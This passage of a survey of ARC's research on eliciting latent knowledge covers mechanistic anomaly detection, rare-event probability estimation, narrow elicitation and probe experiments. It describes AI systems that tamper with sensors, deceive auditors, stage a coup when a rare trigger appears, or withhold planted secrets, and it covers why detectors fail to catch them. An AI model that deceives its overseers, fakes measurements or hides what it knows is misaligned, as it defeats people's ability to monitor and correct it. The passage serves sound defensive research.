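Mechanistic anomaly detection uses such an explanation to check new plans. The builder collects cases where the diamond appears to stay in the vault and really does stay there. They then look for an explanation π of why the predictor, on these inputs, forecasts a diamond that looks the same in every frame and from every camera. When the predictor forecasts similar footage for a new plan, the builder checks whether π also explains that forecast, and treats the plan as suspicious if it doesn't.

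More formally, let *f* be the predictor combined with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond looks safe. Given a training set *D* and a new input *x**, the task is to find how much of

*f*(*x**) − E[*f*]

comes from the mechanisms that explain how *f* varies on *D*. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual *processing*, so a strange input can pass and a perfectly ordinary-looking one can fail.

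Suppose π is that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the atoms aren't stable, and the picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and built the fake to match. If the robber hacks the cameras instead, the picture no longer comes from reflected light. Even a replica correct down to the last atom would fail the test. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't shift them, but here an enormous disturbance happened to leave the same arrangement.

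A real explanation will combine many mechanisms, and tampering may be one of them, since a good predictor will give it a small probability even in training. The builder doesn't know which mechanisms are bad, but may be able to set a limit, ε, on how much of the training behaviour the bad ones explain. The builder then tests whether dropping some mechanisms leaves an explanation that still covers at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour but no longer covers the new case.

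For example, let ε be 0.1%. Suppose tampering accounts for 0.05% of the safe-looking diamonds in training and a heavy door accounts for 10%. If the diamond in a new forecast looks safe because of tampering, the builder can leave tampering out of the explanation and still explain 99.95% of the training behaviour but none of the new case, so the test flags the plan. If it looks safe because of the door, leaving out the door would leave 10% of the training behaviour unexplained, which is more than ε allows, so the test doesn't flag the plan. But if the behaviour depends on 2,000 mechanisms that each account for 0.05%, the test will flag even ordinary cases. The Alignment Research Center considers such false alarms manageable, for instance by making ε smaller.

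It worries more about new ways of doing the right thing. If nobody tried to rob the vault in training, then a clever defence against a robber is also an unusual reason for the diamond to look safe. To separate the defence from tampering, the Center suggests adding a pressure plate under the diamond and explaining why the camera and the plate *agree*:

| New situation | Camera only | Camera and pressure plate |
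|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal the diamond | Normal | Normal |
| The vault stops a robber in a new way | Flagged | Normal |
| A robber tampers with both sensors | Flagged | Flagged |

The explanation now has to account for the sensors' agreement in training and for each sensor's reading in the new case. The test looks for an explanation that does both without explaining why the readings agree in the new case. Such an explanation exists when a robber tampers with both sensors, because it can include the tampering with each sensor without linking the two readings. When the vault defends the diamond, any explanation that meets the requirements also explains the agreement, because explaining the camera's reading requires "the defence kept the diamond safe", and explaining the training data already required "a safe diamond makes the readings agree". ARC thought this looked plausible for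 simple kinds of explanation, but mostly set it aside until it knew how explanations would work.

### Finding the explanations

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible, under this plan or any other. It hoped that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than producing it, in which case a search for the explanation could run alongside the network's training.

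David Matolcsi (2025) gives the most detailed criticism of this hope in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* and two companion posts. He worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plans, though impressed by the team.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and nobody could work out from the model's weights why he became president. An explanation has to treat this as a brute fact. But an explanation that also treats "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to" as a brute fact is useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

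A search rewarded for finding deeper explanations might also use up its resources on irrelevant ones. If a model represents the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected them, the search might rediscover Newton's theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that is planning to deceive someone. Many good explanations also rely on goals. We expect food in the shops because competent people have the job of putting it there. Similarly, "the vault's AI is competent and wants the cameras to show a diamond" explains the footage very well, but equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the picture.

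In the comments, an ARC researcher came to agree that no realistic use of the method could avoid the problem of brute facts. In a longer reply in 2026, ARC said it now wants to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to accept brute facts only about where the data come from. It had once been willing to treat "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact about a chess program. Now it thinks an estimator should be able to work out from the program's weights how much losing the queen lowers the program's chances of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than someone could by playing out a lot of games.

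ARC prefers simple facts about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up a tiny part of the network, but "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. ARC also no longer tries to decide in advance which behaviours deserve an explanation. One explanation, about as large as the network, should cover all the structure the network has learned, and the estimator handles unimportant details by computing for longer.

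ARC accepts that nobody can promise that an AI built by the vault's AI will be aligned. It aims only to align systems like today's and to give better methods to whoever designs their successors, human or not.

These answers are clearer than what Matolcsi had to work with, but they require much more. According to the reply itself, they make the plan look a lot more ambitious because they move the difficulty into its earlier steps.

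### Telling mechanisms apart

An explanation is no use if checking a new case against it takes too long, or gives the wrong verdict. ARC treats this as a problem in its own right, in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends a swarm of tiny robots to grab the diamond. The vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down, and the diamond drops back into place. It is hard to see why this would count as the usual reason for a safe diamond when tampering doesn't. Others at ARC agreed that such cases would cause false alarms but expected them to be rare, while Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar drill. Without an algorithm to test, they couldn't settle the question. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty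 and Belrose (2025) tested some early detectors on language models and found none that worked across all models and tasks.

ARC often studied an easier version called safe distillation, in which a fast model that people don't trust has learned to give the same answers as a slow model that they do trust. Here, at least, an anomaly is clearly defined as the fast model departing from what the slow one would do. The detector has to notice this without taking the time to run the slow model. But suppose the fast model is a strong chess program and the slow one searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, yet Matolcsi can't imagine matching the fast model's neurons to the slow one's search steps.

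For the harder version, ARC hoped to use the fact that half-finished tampering looks odd. If we delete half the actions of a vault that is honestly guarding the diamond, a robber may get away with it, but all the cameras will show the same empty pedestal. If we delete half the actions of a vault that is faking the footage, one camera may show a diamond and another may not. Matolcsi likes this idea but lists several gaps:

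- An AI can hire people to do the tampering. Deleting half of *its* actions then probably means that nobody gets hired, and the cameras agree.
- The robber may be tampering too. An honest vault with half its actions deleted protects only half the cameras, so it looks guilty. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution.
- The number of ways to delete some of the actions grows exponentially, although a clever search might get around this.

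Christiano argued against an earlier proposal using a plan in which an AI cuts its own power if any action changes. That plan would pass this test as well. ARC would probably respond by deleting parts of the *explanation* instead of the actions, but Matolcsi never managed to understand how that would work.

ARC also hoped to catch an AI that behaves well in training but later turns against people. Matolcsi points out that such an AI may be acting for the same reason in both cases, since it always does whatever best helps it gain power.

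### Probabilities too small to sample

The other planned use of explanations is to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic, and then train it until the estimate is low. Running the model and counting catastrophes doesn't work when they are rare. A test of 10,000 runs will probably include none, whether the true rate is one in 100,000 or one in a trillion.

Knowing the model's structure could greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so measuring it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring each condition separately and multiplying the probabilities takes about three million runs.

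ARC's approach already involved multiplying probabilities like this when Matolcsi was there, and he objects in *Low Probability Estimation* that the conditions may not be independent. Suppose a model misbehaves only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. Whether these qualities tend to occur together depends on the people who write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about it. ARC's usual response was that its estimates only have to be as good as the model's knowledge. After more than a year there, Matolcsi still couldn't say what this meant. If it means extracting the probability a scheming model assigns to having an opportunity to strike, doing so is itself an ELK problem.

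Some triggers are also too rare for any estimate to help. In an old example of Christiano's, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then stages a coup. Prompts that people could construct beforehand would almost never contain the factors, so training against the estimated risk would have practically no effect on the AI's plan. ARC accepts this too, and thinks it will need a more sophisticated method.

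Early experiments, some of which Jacob Hilton of ARC described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, were discouraging. On language models with one to four layers, methods that used the network's internals did better than plain sampling but worse than the best methods that used only its behaviour.

### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a more concrete goal, the "matching sampling principle". This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation that lets an estimator predict the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the network's list of parameters, and the estimator must be "mechanistic", a term ARC can't yet define formally. Suppose an estimator tries 100 of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs, and the output is 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate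 of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimator that starts from a guess of 0 and has no other argument must answer 100/2ⁿ, because it can't assume that the other inputs behave like the ones it tried. This matters for safety because people can't assume that a deceptive model will keep behaving as it did in tests.

ARC has made this work for untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculated how the statistics of the activations change from layer to layer in simple networks with random weights, without running any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their method beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of computation, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. They also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method is faster than sampling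 by a factor proportional to the network's width, at least for polynomial activation functions. Its advantage was greatest for rare events.

Random networks need no explanation because they contain no learned structure. In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by an ARC researcher in 2026, says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of identifying structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC plans to record each structure as it forms during training, since someone could scramble a finished network so thoroughly that nobody could learn anything from its weights. Mechanistic anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". Many at ARC are still optimistic about it, but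 nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he thinks is less likely than not. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. According to Matolcsi, ARC's staff had usually said 10–20%.

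Christiano's 50% estimate from 2021 was the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, not that ARC would find one in time, so these figures don't show how far it has fallen. The new bet is easier to check because, if it fails, Christiano thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

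## Narrower versions of the problem and questions without a clear answer

ARC is interested in explanations partly because it hopes they could be used to distinguish a safe diamond from a fake one without anyone having to define a correct translation. When translation is only difficult, an honest reporter exists and the builder has to make training find it. But Christiano and colleagues have no general definition of an honest translation, and so far they have only needed to consider cases where the right one is obvious. If a strategy handled all of those, the breaker could look for a case where it isn't clear what the reporter should do.

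### Which internal states are beliefs

Derek Shiller points out that a predictor may contain many representations that it doesn't believe. Suppose it stores sentences, and one of them is "The diamond is on the pedestal". This could be the predictor's own view, or its model of what a guard or a thief thinks. A careful predictor might also simulate what another superintelligent AI would conclude from the same sensors. If that simulated AI was nearly always right in training, the reporter could learn to translate its opinions instead of the predictor's. The reporter would then fail even though it translates accurately and doesn't simulate a human.

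A reporter that finds the right sentences still has to work out what is implicit in them. Someone watching a film infers that a few hours have passed between two scenes. A lazy student who skipped some chapters of a novel also infers what must have happened in them, and puts it in the book report. We can usually tell these two kinds of inference apart for films and novels, but Shiller sees no obvious way to do so for a system of representation that we don't understand.

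ARC's informal signs of knowledge help with the first problem. One sign is that the predictor's forecast fits the world better if the true answer holds than if the reporter's answer does. Suppose the predictor forecasts that a pressure plate will show no weight because a thief has taken the diamond. That forecast would have been wrong if the diamond had stayed on the plate, so the predictor's knowledge is that the diamond is gone, whatever an imagined guard believes. These signs help people judge a finished counterexample, but they don't give the builder a way to train the reporter.

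### Asking only clear questions

ARC responds by limiting the goal to "narrow elicitation", in which a reporter fails only if it gives a wrong answer to a question that already means something to the person asking and would have a clear answer for anyone who understood what had happened. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. For example, quickly swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly robbery, but it's not clear whether replacing its atoms one at a time with new carbon atoms over many years is too.

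Christiano and colleagues mainly want to know why the cameras show what they show. Outside the toy example, the cameras would show people who look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met these people's needs, they went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded it. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, the people might be actors or automata, or tiny computers might control some of their neurons. In all of these cases, the footage looks normal only because someone worked hard to make it look that way. The reporter may attribute the normal-looking footage to chance or to something beyond human understanding, as long as it doesn't give the ordinary explanation.

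They work through several awkward cases to show what this requires.

**The replaced chair.** An AI might model the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. If someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago, the AI should still answer "yes", because "it's the same chair" is the person's explanation for why the chair looks the same now as it did then. Suppose someone secretly replaced the chair in that minute, either all at once or one tiny piece at a time. In both cases, it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, even if people can argue about whether a chair replaced piece by piece is still the same chair.

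In the miasma example, the AI knows that viruses cause flu, while people blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, something real caused the pattern that people attribute to miasma, so the reporter should say that miasma was present. If a poisoner got the guest list and poisoned all ten, the reporter should say that miasma wasn't the cause. ARC wouldn't accept either case as a counterexample to a strategy, because the theory of miasma is too vague to settle many questions. The example also shows how limited narrow elicitation is, since a reporter can meet its standard and still leave people believing in miasma.

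If an AI builds a strawberry from scratch, there may be no clear answer to whether the result is really a strawberry. It is easier to ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry grew on a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier strawberry, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. If we trace the artificial one back, we soon reach a point where the best explanation in human terms is that some atoms happened to form a strawberry.

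In later work on explanations, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes using causes to identify the concept itself. ARC suggests testing this on a Game of Life grid with two sensors, at (25, 25) and (75, 75). In training, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a single glider has travelled from one to the other. In a new case, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing, so the readings are the same but the usual cause is missing. A method that could detect this difference would have identified the concept of a glider without anyone describing one. In its post on finding gliders, ARC says the same approach would apply to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum field theory. The approach depends on finding the explanations.

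Narrow elicitation is designed to leave some strange events unreported. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence him when he picks a random number, and he says "7". People would explain the choice as random, and ARC accepts the same explanation from the reporter. But if Bob correctly names the capital of France, people assume that he remembers it. If a machine has replaced that part of his brain and produces the answer, the reporter must not say he learned it at school. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by acting only through events that people already attribute to chance.

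### Choosing whom to trust

Christiano and colleagues nonetheless think there is a good chance that narrow answers are enough to use powerful AI safely. If AI keeps people safe and gives them time to become wiser, they can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. Borderline cases matter less than they seem to, because once it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. The AI can avoid such futures without deciding whether the people in them count as alive and healthy.

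The AI still has to choose between plans whose effects reach far beyond anything its owner can judge today. The proposal is to have the owner choose whom to trust, one step at a time:

1. The AI predicts many possible futures. Each contains people the owner could defer to, usually the owner a day later.
2. The owner asks narrow questions about what happened to these people and picks the one they trust most. If tomorrow's owner has eaten in one future and missed a meal in another, they will probably pick the first.
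3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick, then whom the next person would pick, and so on for a long time.
4. It takes the action that the last person in the chain likes best.

Nobody in the chain has to look further ahead than they can understand. The AI also doesn't need to know in detail what distant generations will want. It can protect people and gather resources, then let them decide how to use those resources.

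This assumes that keeping people safe and fairly happy is compatible with competing with other AIs for resources, and that people will accept an AI that mostly waits for them to make up their minds. It also assumes that the AI and the people in the chain reason sensibly about the situation.

Small risks can add up over a long chain. If each day's choice had a one-in-1,000 chance of going badly wrong, a chain covering two years would probably contain at least one bad mistake. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already take this risk, because what they do each day affects who they become. The comparison is fair as long as the AI doesn't offer people much stranger choices than ordinary life does.

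The AI could also make people easy to please instead of helping them. To remove this incentive, someone from one predicted future would judge a different future, so that manipulating the people in a future can't improve that future's score.

Manipulation by outsiders is harder to handle, because narrow questions may not reveal it. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows the owner a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later the owner is devoted to making paperclips, and nothing in between looks suspicious. Christiano and colleagues would compare this future with others in which the owner saw a different advertisement. The owner wouldn't have cared beforehand which advertisement they saw, and in nearly all of the other futures they have no interest in paperclips. The AI can therefore discount the owner's unusual devotion to paperclips without knowing how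 the advertisement worked.

But the usual conclusion can be wrong. Suppose people need a particular mixture of gases to think clearly, and most other mixtures slowly drive them mad. If the AI compares many possible atmospheres, sane people will be in the minority. Christiano and colleagues would correct for this by favouring conditions similar to those people are adapted to. The AI then has to judge which changes to people's surroundings are dangerous, and it can't do that from narrow answers alone. The researchers describe the approach as a best guess that needs much more work, so solving narrow ELK would leave much of the plan unfinished.

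### Whether a reporter can know when to stop

Narrow elicitation requires a reporter that goes beyond what people can check but doesn't give confident answers where a question has lost its clear meaning. *Implications of automated ontology identification* (Flint and colleagues, 2022) argues that a method guaranteed to do even a little of this would imply surprisingly much. The method starts from an "easy set" *E* of cases that people can label perfectly, and must meet two requirements:

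- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", though it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- **Generalization:** it answers "yes" in at least one case outside *E*.

If *B* is the set of cases where the reporter answers "yes" and *T* the set where "yes" is true, then *B* ⊆ *T* and *B* ⊄ *E*. Because every "yes" is certain to be right, the builder can add the new cases to the easy set and repeat the process with a new predictor and reporter:

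*E*ₖ₊₁ = *E*ₖ ∪ *B*ₖ

If the method always works and the number of cases is finite, it can stop only when the easy set contains every true "yes". A small set of easy examples would then be enough to recognize every plan that keeps the diamond safe, however strange.

Flint and colleagues find this hard to believe because people extend their concepts to suit their purposes. One of them was at a paragliding event that treated licensed and unlicensed pilots differently. When a very experienced pilot from another country arrived without the local licence, the organizers had to decide which group the pilot belonged in. Several answers were sensible given the facts, and the organizers chose the one that suited their goals.

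A reply under the essay gives a more worrying example. A robot surgeon turns a dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ looks healthy, but the dog can't live on any food on Earth and starves. Turning a diamond into its mirror image would do no harm. The reporter seems to need to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to recognize that "healthy" no longer means what the owner thinks, while "diamond" still does, but its training data contained only answers to factual questions. Robert Miles, in *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, makes a related argument against ELK's aim of learning human concepts while leaving human values to humans.

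One of several objections from commenters was that a reporter's labels can't add evidence that wasn't in the original data. The reply was that repeating the process might just be a slow way to work out what the data already implied, which leaves open how much the data implied.

Another commenter objected to the assumption that each round can find a useful new predictor. ELK doesn't need this, since a method could go from the cases people can label to many that they can't, and then get stuck. Even endless progress might not amount to much. Suppose the task is to decide whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and the easy set includes only essays up to a certain length. Each round could handle essays with one more blank space at the end by deleting the space and classifying the rest. The method would keep solving new cases without learning anything more about astrology. The reply conceded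 that the guarantee might have to cover a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round. If that share were a tenth, 44 rounds would leave less than 1% unsolved, but this is a much stronger requirement than solving one new case per round.

Absolute safety is also unrealistic. With a 1% chance of a false "yes" in each round, the chance of no errors after 100 rounds is 37%. The builder could train several reporters on different kinds of sensor and accept a "yes" only if they all agree, but the reporters might all make the same mistake.

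Finally, the argument excludes ambiguous cases at the start but later includes the claim that it would be strange if a reporter could handle them. A reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the vault could look for a plan that keeps the diamond *clearly* safe. This is close to what ARC wants. The mirrored dog shows why it may be difficult, because an owner who has never heard of mirror-image molecules would not know that the question has become unclear. The owner could discover the problem by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, but might not think to ask.

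Flint and colleagues' argument gives a reason to doubt that examples of clear questions are enough to teach a reporter which questions are unclear. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of impossibility, and their argument doesn't rule out a reporter that handles many clear cases and then stops.

### Settling for less

The most modest goal for a builder is a trustworthy answer to one question, such as whether anyone has tampered with the cameras. The owners would then learn nothing about harm outside the view of working cameras. If the builder trained a general reporter to agree with this answer, the reporter could still simulate a person on any questions that the trusted answer doesn't constrain.

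Another aim is a reporter that computes an honest translation internally but doesn't always report it. Its answers can't be relied on to be honest until someone extracts the part that does the translating.

The owners could instead train a varied group of reporters and reject any plan that at least one of them objects to. Christiano and colleagues would apply the same rule to evidence, and distrust any observation that at least one reporter calls mistaken. This would cause more false alarms. If each of 50 reporters wrongly rejects 1% of safe plans, and their errors are independent, the group rejects about 40% of safe plans. The vault's search will also favour plans that no reporter objects to. Given time, the researchers would test such groups by training them on labels from weaker evaluators and checking their answers against evaluators kept out of training.

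A builder could also aim for a method that works on likely predictors instead of all possible ones. Real networks are messy, and most of their parameters probably don't belong to a single model of the world. In a caricature by Christiano and colleagues, a method that fails once a predictor's Bayes net has a billion parameters might keep working on real networks until they have a trillion. Such a method could be useful for years, but there would be no guarantee that it would work on the next model. The Alignment Research Center would still welcome a practical method for realistic networks, even if it didn't work at every scale.

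ARC mostly analyzes a narrower version of the problem, in which the predictor reasons with a fixed model of the world. It calls the task of matching that model to human concepts "ontology identification". But a predictor might train a small model while processing an input, for instance to simulate an unfamiliar kind of object quickly. The reporter would then need a new translator for each such inner model. The easiest way to do well in training might be to fit that translator to the answers people would give, which would be human simulation again, this time for the inner model.

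In 2021 Christiano and colleagues couldn't say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They thought their practical measures, including groups of reporters, would almost certainly fail on large models that learn or plan internally. They also hoped to help people find the inner model and apply ELK to it directly, but that requires a method that already works on simpler predictors.

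## Experiments with trained models

ARC's counterexamples describe reporters that training could produce. Experiments can show which kind of reporter training does produce in particular cases, but researchers can grade a reporter's answers only if they know the truth. So they usually train a model to give false answers or keep a secret, withhold the truth during the reporter's training, and then test how much of it the reporter recovers.

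### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when "Bob" did. Under the faulty rule for addition, a sum is correct only if its first digit is one too high.

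The reporter was a linear probe, which scores a statement with a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained to predict Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the true answers in Alice's prompts scored 0.87. The best probe trained only on Alice's easy questions scored 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

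In Alice's prompts, the truth and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. Probes on the network's middle layers mostly learned to track the truth, but those on later layers sometimes learned to predict the output. This gives some support to ARC's idea of penalizing a reporter for relying on downstream variables.

The counterexamples assume that translating is much more complex than simulating a person, and this experiment doesn't test that. A linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, was enough to read the truth and is too simple to contain a model of human reasoning. Most of the fine-tuning was also light. When the researchers changed all of the models' weights instead, the best method recovered 69% of the gap, compared with 76% for the same models with light fine-tuning.

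### Detecting anomalies without the name

Mallen and colleagues also built an anomaly detector, which learned the usual pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and measured how far a new case departed from it. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without being trained on any of Bob's examples.

But every normal example contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston and colleagues therefore repeated the test in 2025 with 16 names for each character, fitting the detectors on some names and testing them on others. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, the change made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition. On Llama 3.1 8B, average scores for tasks other than arithmetic were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance.

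Some of these failures may be only weak evidence against the detectors. On three of the tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to treat the two kinds of name differently, so there was little to detect. In one set of science questions, over 99% of the easy examples were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, which could make even honest answers look anomalous. But detection was also poor on two tasks where Llama had learned the difference.

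These detectors look for statistically unusual activations or effects inside the network. None of them uses an explanation of why the model normally behaves as it does, so the results don't show whether ARC's version would work. They are some evidence, though, that simple statistics won't be enough.

### Tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets, one of which is a Python version of the SmartVault. The vault is a list that starts out containing a Diamond object. A protector and a robber each run code, and three checks then test the vault's shine, its hardness and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. Sometimes the code removes the diamond and rewrites the vault so that all three checks still pass.

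The researchers trained a small language model to predict the checks, and it achieved an average AUROC of 0.97. They then tried to distinguish real diamonds from faked ones, using trustworthy labels only for simple code that never tampers successfully.

One of their methods used tampering that fools some checks but not others. If one check passes and another fails, there has probably been tampering. The researchers trained a probe to recognize such cases, hoping it would also recognize tampering that fools every check. It beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, where the task is to tell whether a program that passes its tests is correct, no method improved much on the baselines.

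Another dataset contains stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may deceive the auditors instead. Probes trained only on the trusted stories, which were easy cases with correct labels, did worse than chance on the hard cases, scoring fake successes as more genuine than real ones.

This experiment resembles ARC's problem more closely than the quirky models do, because the underlying model predicts sensor readings and the sensors can be fooled. But people wrote all the tampering code, so people understand all of it. The best method also needs failed tampering attempts to learn from, and a sufficiently competent vault AI might not produce any.

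### Consistency as a sign of truth

Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt proposed a way to find a model's knowledge without any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, puts each question to the model twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no". If a probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*₊ and *p*₋ of being true, training minimizes the average of

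(*p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1)² + min(*p*₊, *p*₋)²

The first term penalizes the probe unless the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes the uninformative answer of ½ for both.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that features other than knowledge can also satisfy these conditions. For any binary property *h* of a question, a probe that sets *p*₊ = *h* and *p*₋ = 1 − *h* has zero loss. In some of their experiments, the prompt described a character's opinion, and the method could detect whether a statement agreed with that character.

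A human simulator would pass the same test, because people rarely believe both a statement and its negation. ARC's consistency checks compare many more answers, so this failure doesn't directly apply to them, but it fits the breaker's general argument that several stories can be equally consistent.

Mallen and colleagues also found that contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when they trained it on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when they trained it on all the data, even though the method is meant to learn from unlabelled questions.

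### What the model finds most salient

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests both unsupervised methods and methods that learn from easy questions with known answers. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was given many maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. When the prompt also said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2.

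The researchers think a feature interferes more with these methods when it is more salient to the model. In a dataset of political claims, nearly every method sorted the claims by political leaning, even when the prompt was about whether they were factually correct.

Another experiment tested how well methods could distinguish malicious computer commands from safe ones when the training data was 99% or 100% safe. No method that used this data scored above 0.75. A probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion one. The larger model's result is impressive because comparing numbers has nothing to do with malicious commands, but a builder couldn't have relied on it in advance.

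In a third test, the researchers mixed maths problems with political value judgements that have no objective answer. All the methods produced about as much confidence on the value judgements as on the maths. This matters for narrow elicitation because the reporter must detect when a question has no clear answer.

The character's opinion stands in for the human simulator here, since a method can report either what is true or what somebody believes. But this character is easy to simulate because the prompt states the opinion outright. The experiment therefore tests which of two available features a method picks up. It does not show whether training would produce a complicated simulation of a person when the alternative is a complicated translation.

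### When truth and expectation come apart

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement, about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its original answer because a user who claims expertise prefers another.

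The probes scored about the same when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. In this test, the researchers counted *true* statements as lies because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked truth should get these cases backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes seem to have tracked neither reliably.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on all of them, so the model's activations contained the information. This helps only a builder who has examples of every kind of lie, and ELK assumes nobody does. The model also may not use the direction that this probe found. Pushing the activations along it slightly worsened the model's answers, while directions specific to one kind of truth worked better. ARC counts something as knowledge only if it helps the model make good predictions, so a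 probe that accurately separates true statements from false ones may not have found what the model knows in ARC's sense.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) comes closest to reproducing the tie between ARC's two reporters, which fit the training data equally well. A model learns a secret bit and must tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true answer is also the one the task calls for. Probes trained to find the truth in these conversations scored near zero on the final layer when the model was talking to a rival, because they had learned to track the answer the task called for. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

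Mallen and colleagues had found that probes trained on honest answers usually continued to follow the truth. The two results are compatible, because probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. The kind of reporter that training produces seems to depend on where in the model it reads and which feature is most prominent there. The remedy in the newer experiment was to label cases where the honest answer differs from the model's output. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies when developers have no such cases.

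### Models with planted secrets

Rather than making a model err, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They made three kinds:

- A Taboo model gives hints about a secret word but never states it.
- A second model follows an instruction hidden in a simple text encoding, and refuses to reveal it.
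- A third gives advice suited to a user of one gender, and denies knowing the user's gender.

To check that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that required the information. The models did about as well as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt. Another AI then tried to guess each secret using various tools.

The most effective tools worked only through the model's text. One started the model's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another had the model write the *user's* next message. Tools that read the activations also helped, but less. The text-based tools probably worked because the training had taught the assistant character to keep the secret but had done little to the knowledge itself. *Split Personality Training* (2026) builds on a similar idea by training a second persona inside the model, rather than a separate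 decoder, to report what the model knows.

These experiments test whether people can recover knowledge that a model withholds. They don't test ontology mismatch, because a secret word or a user's gender is already a human concept. The secrets are also artificial, except in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which uses Chinese models that weren't censored for research purposes.

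### Reporters that read activations

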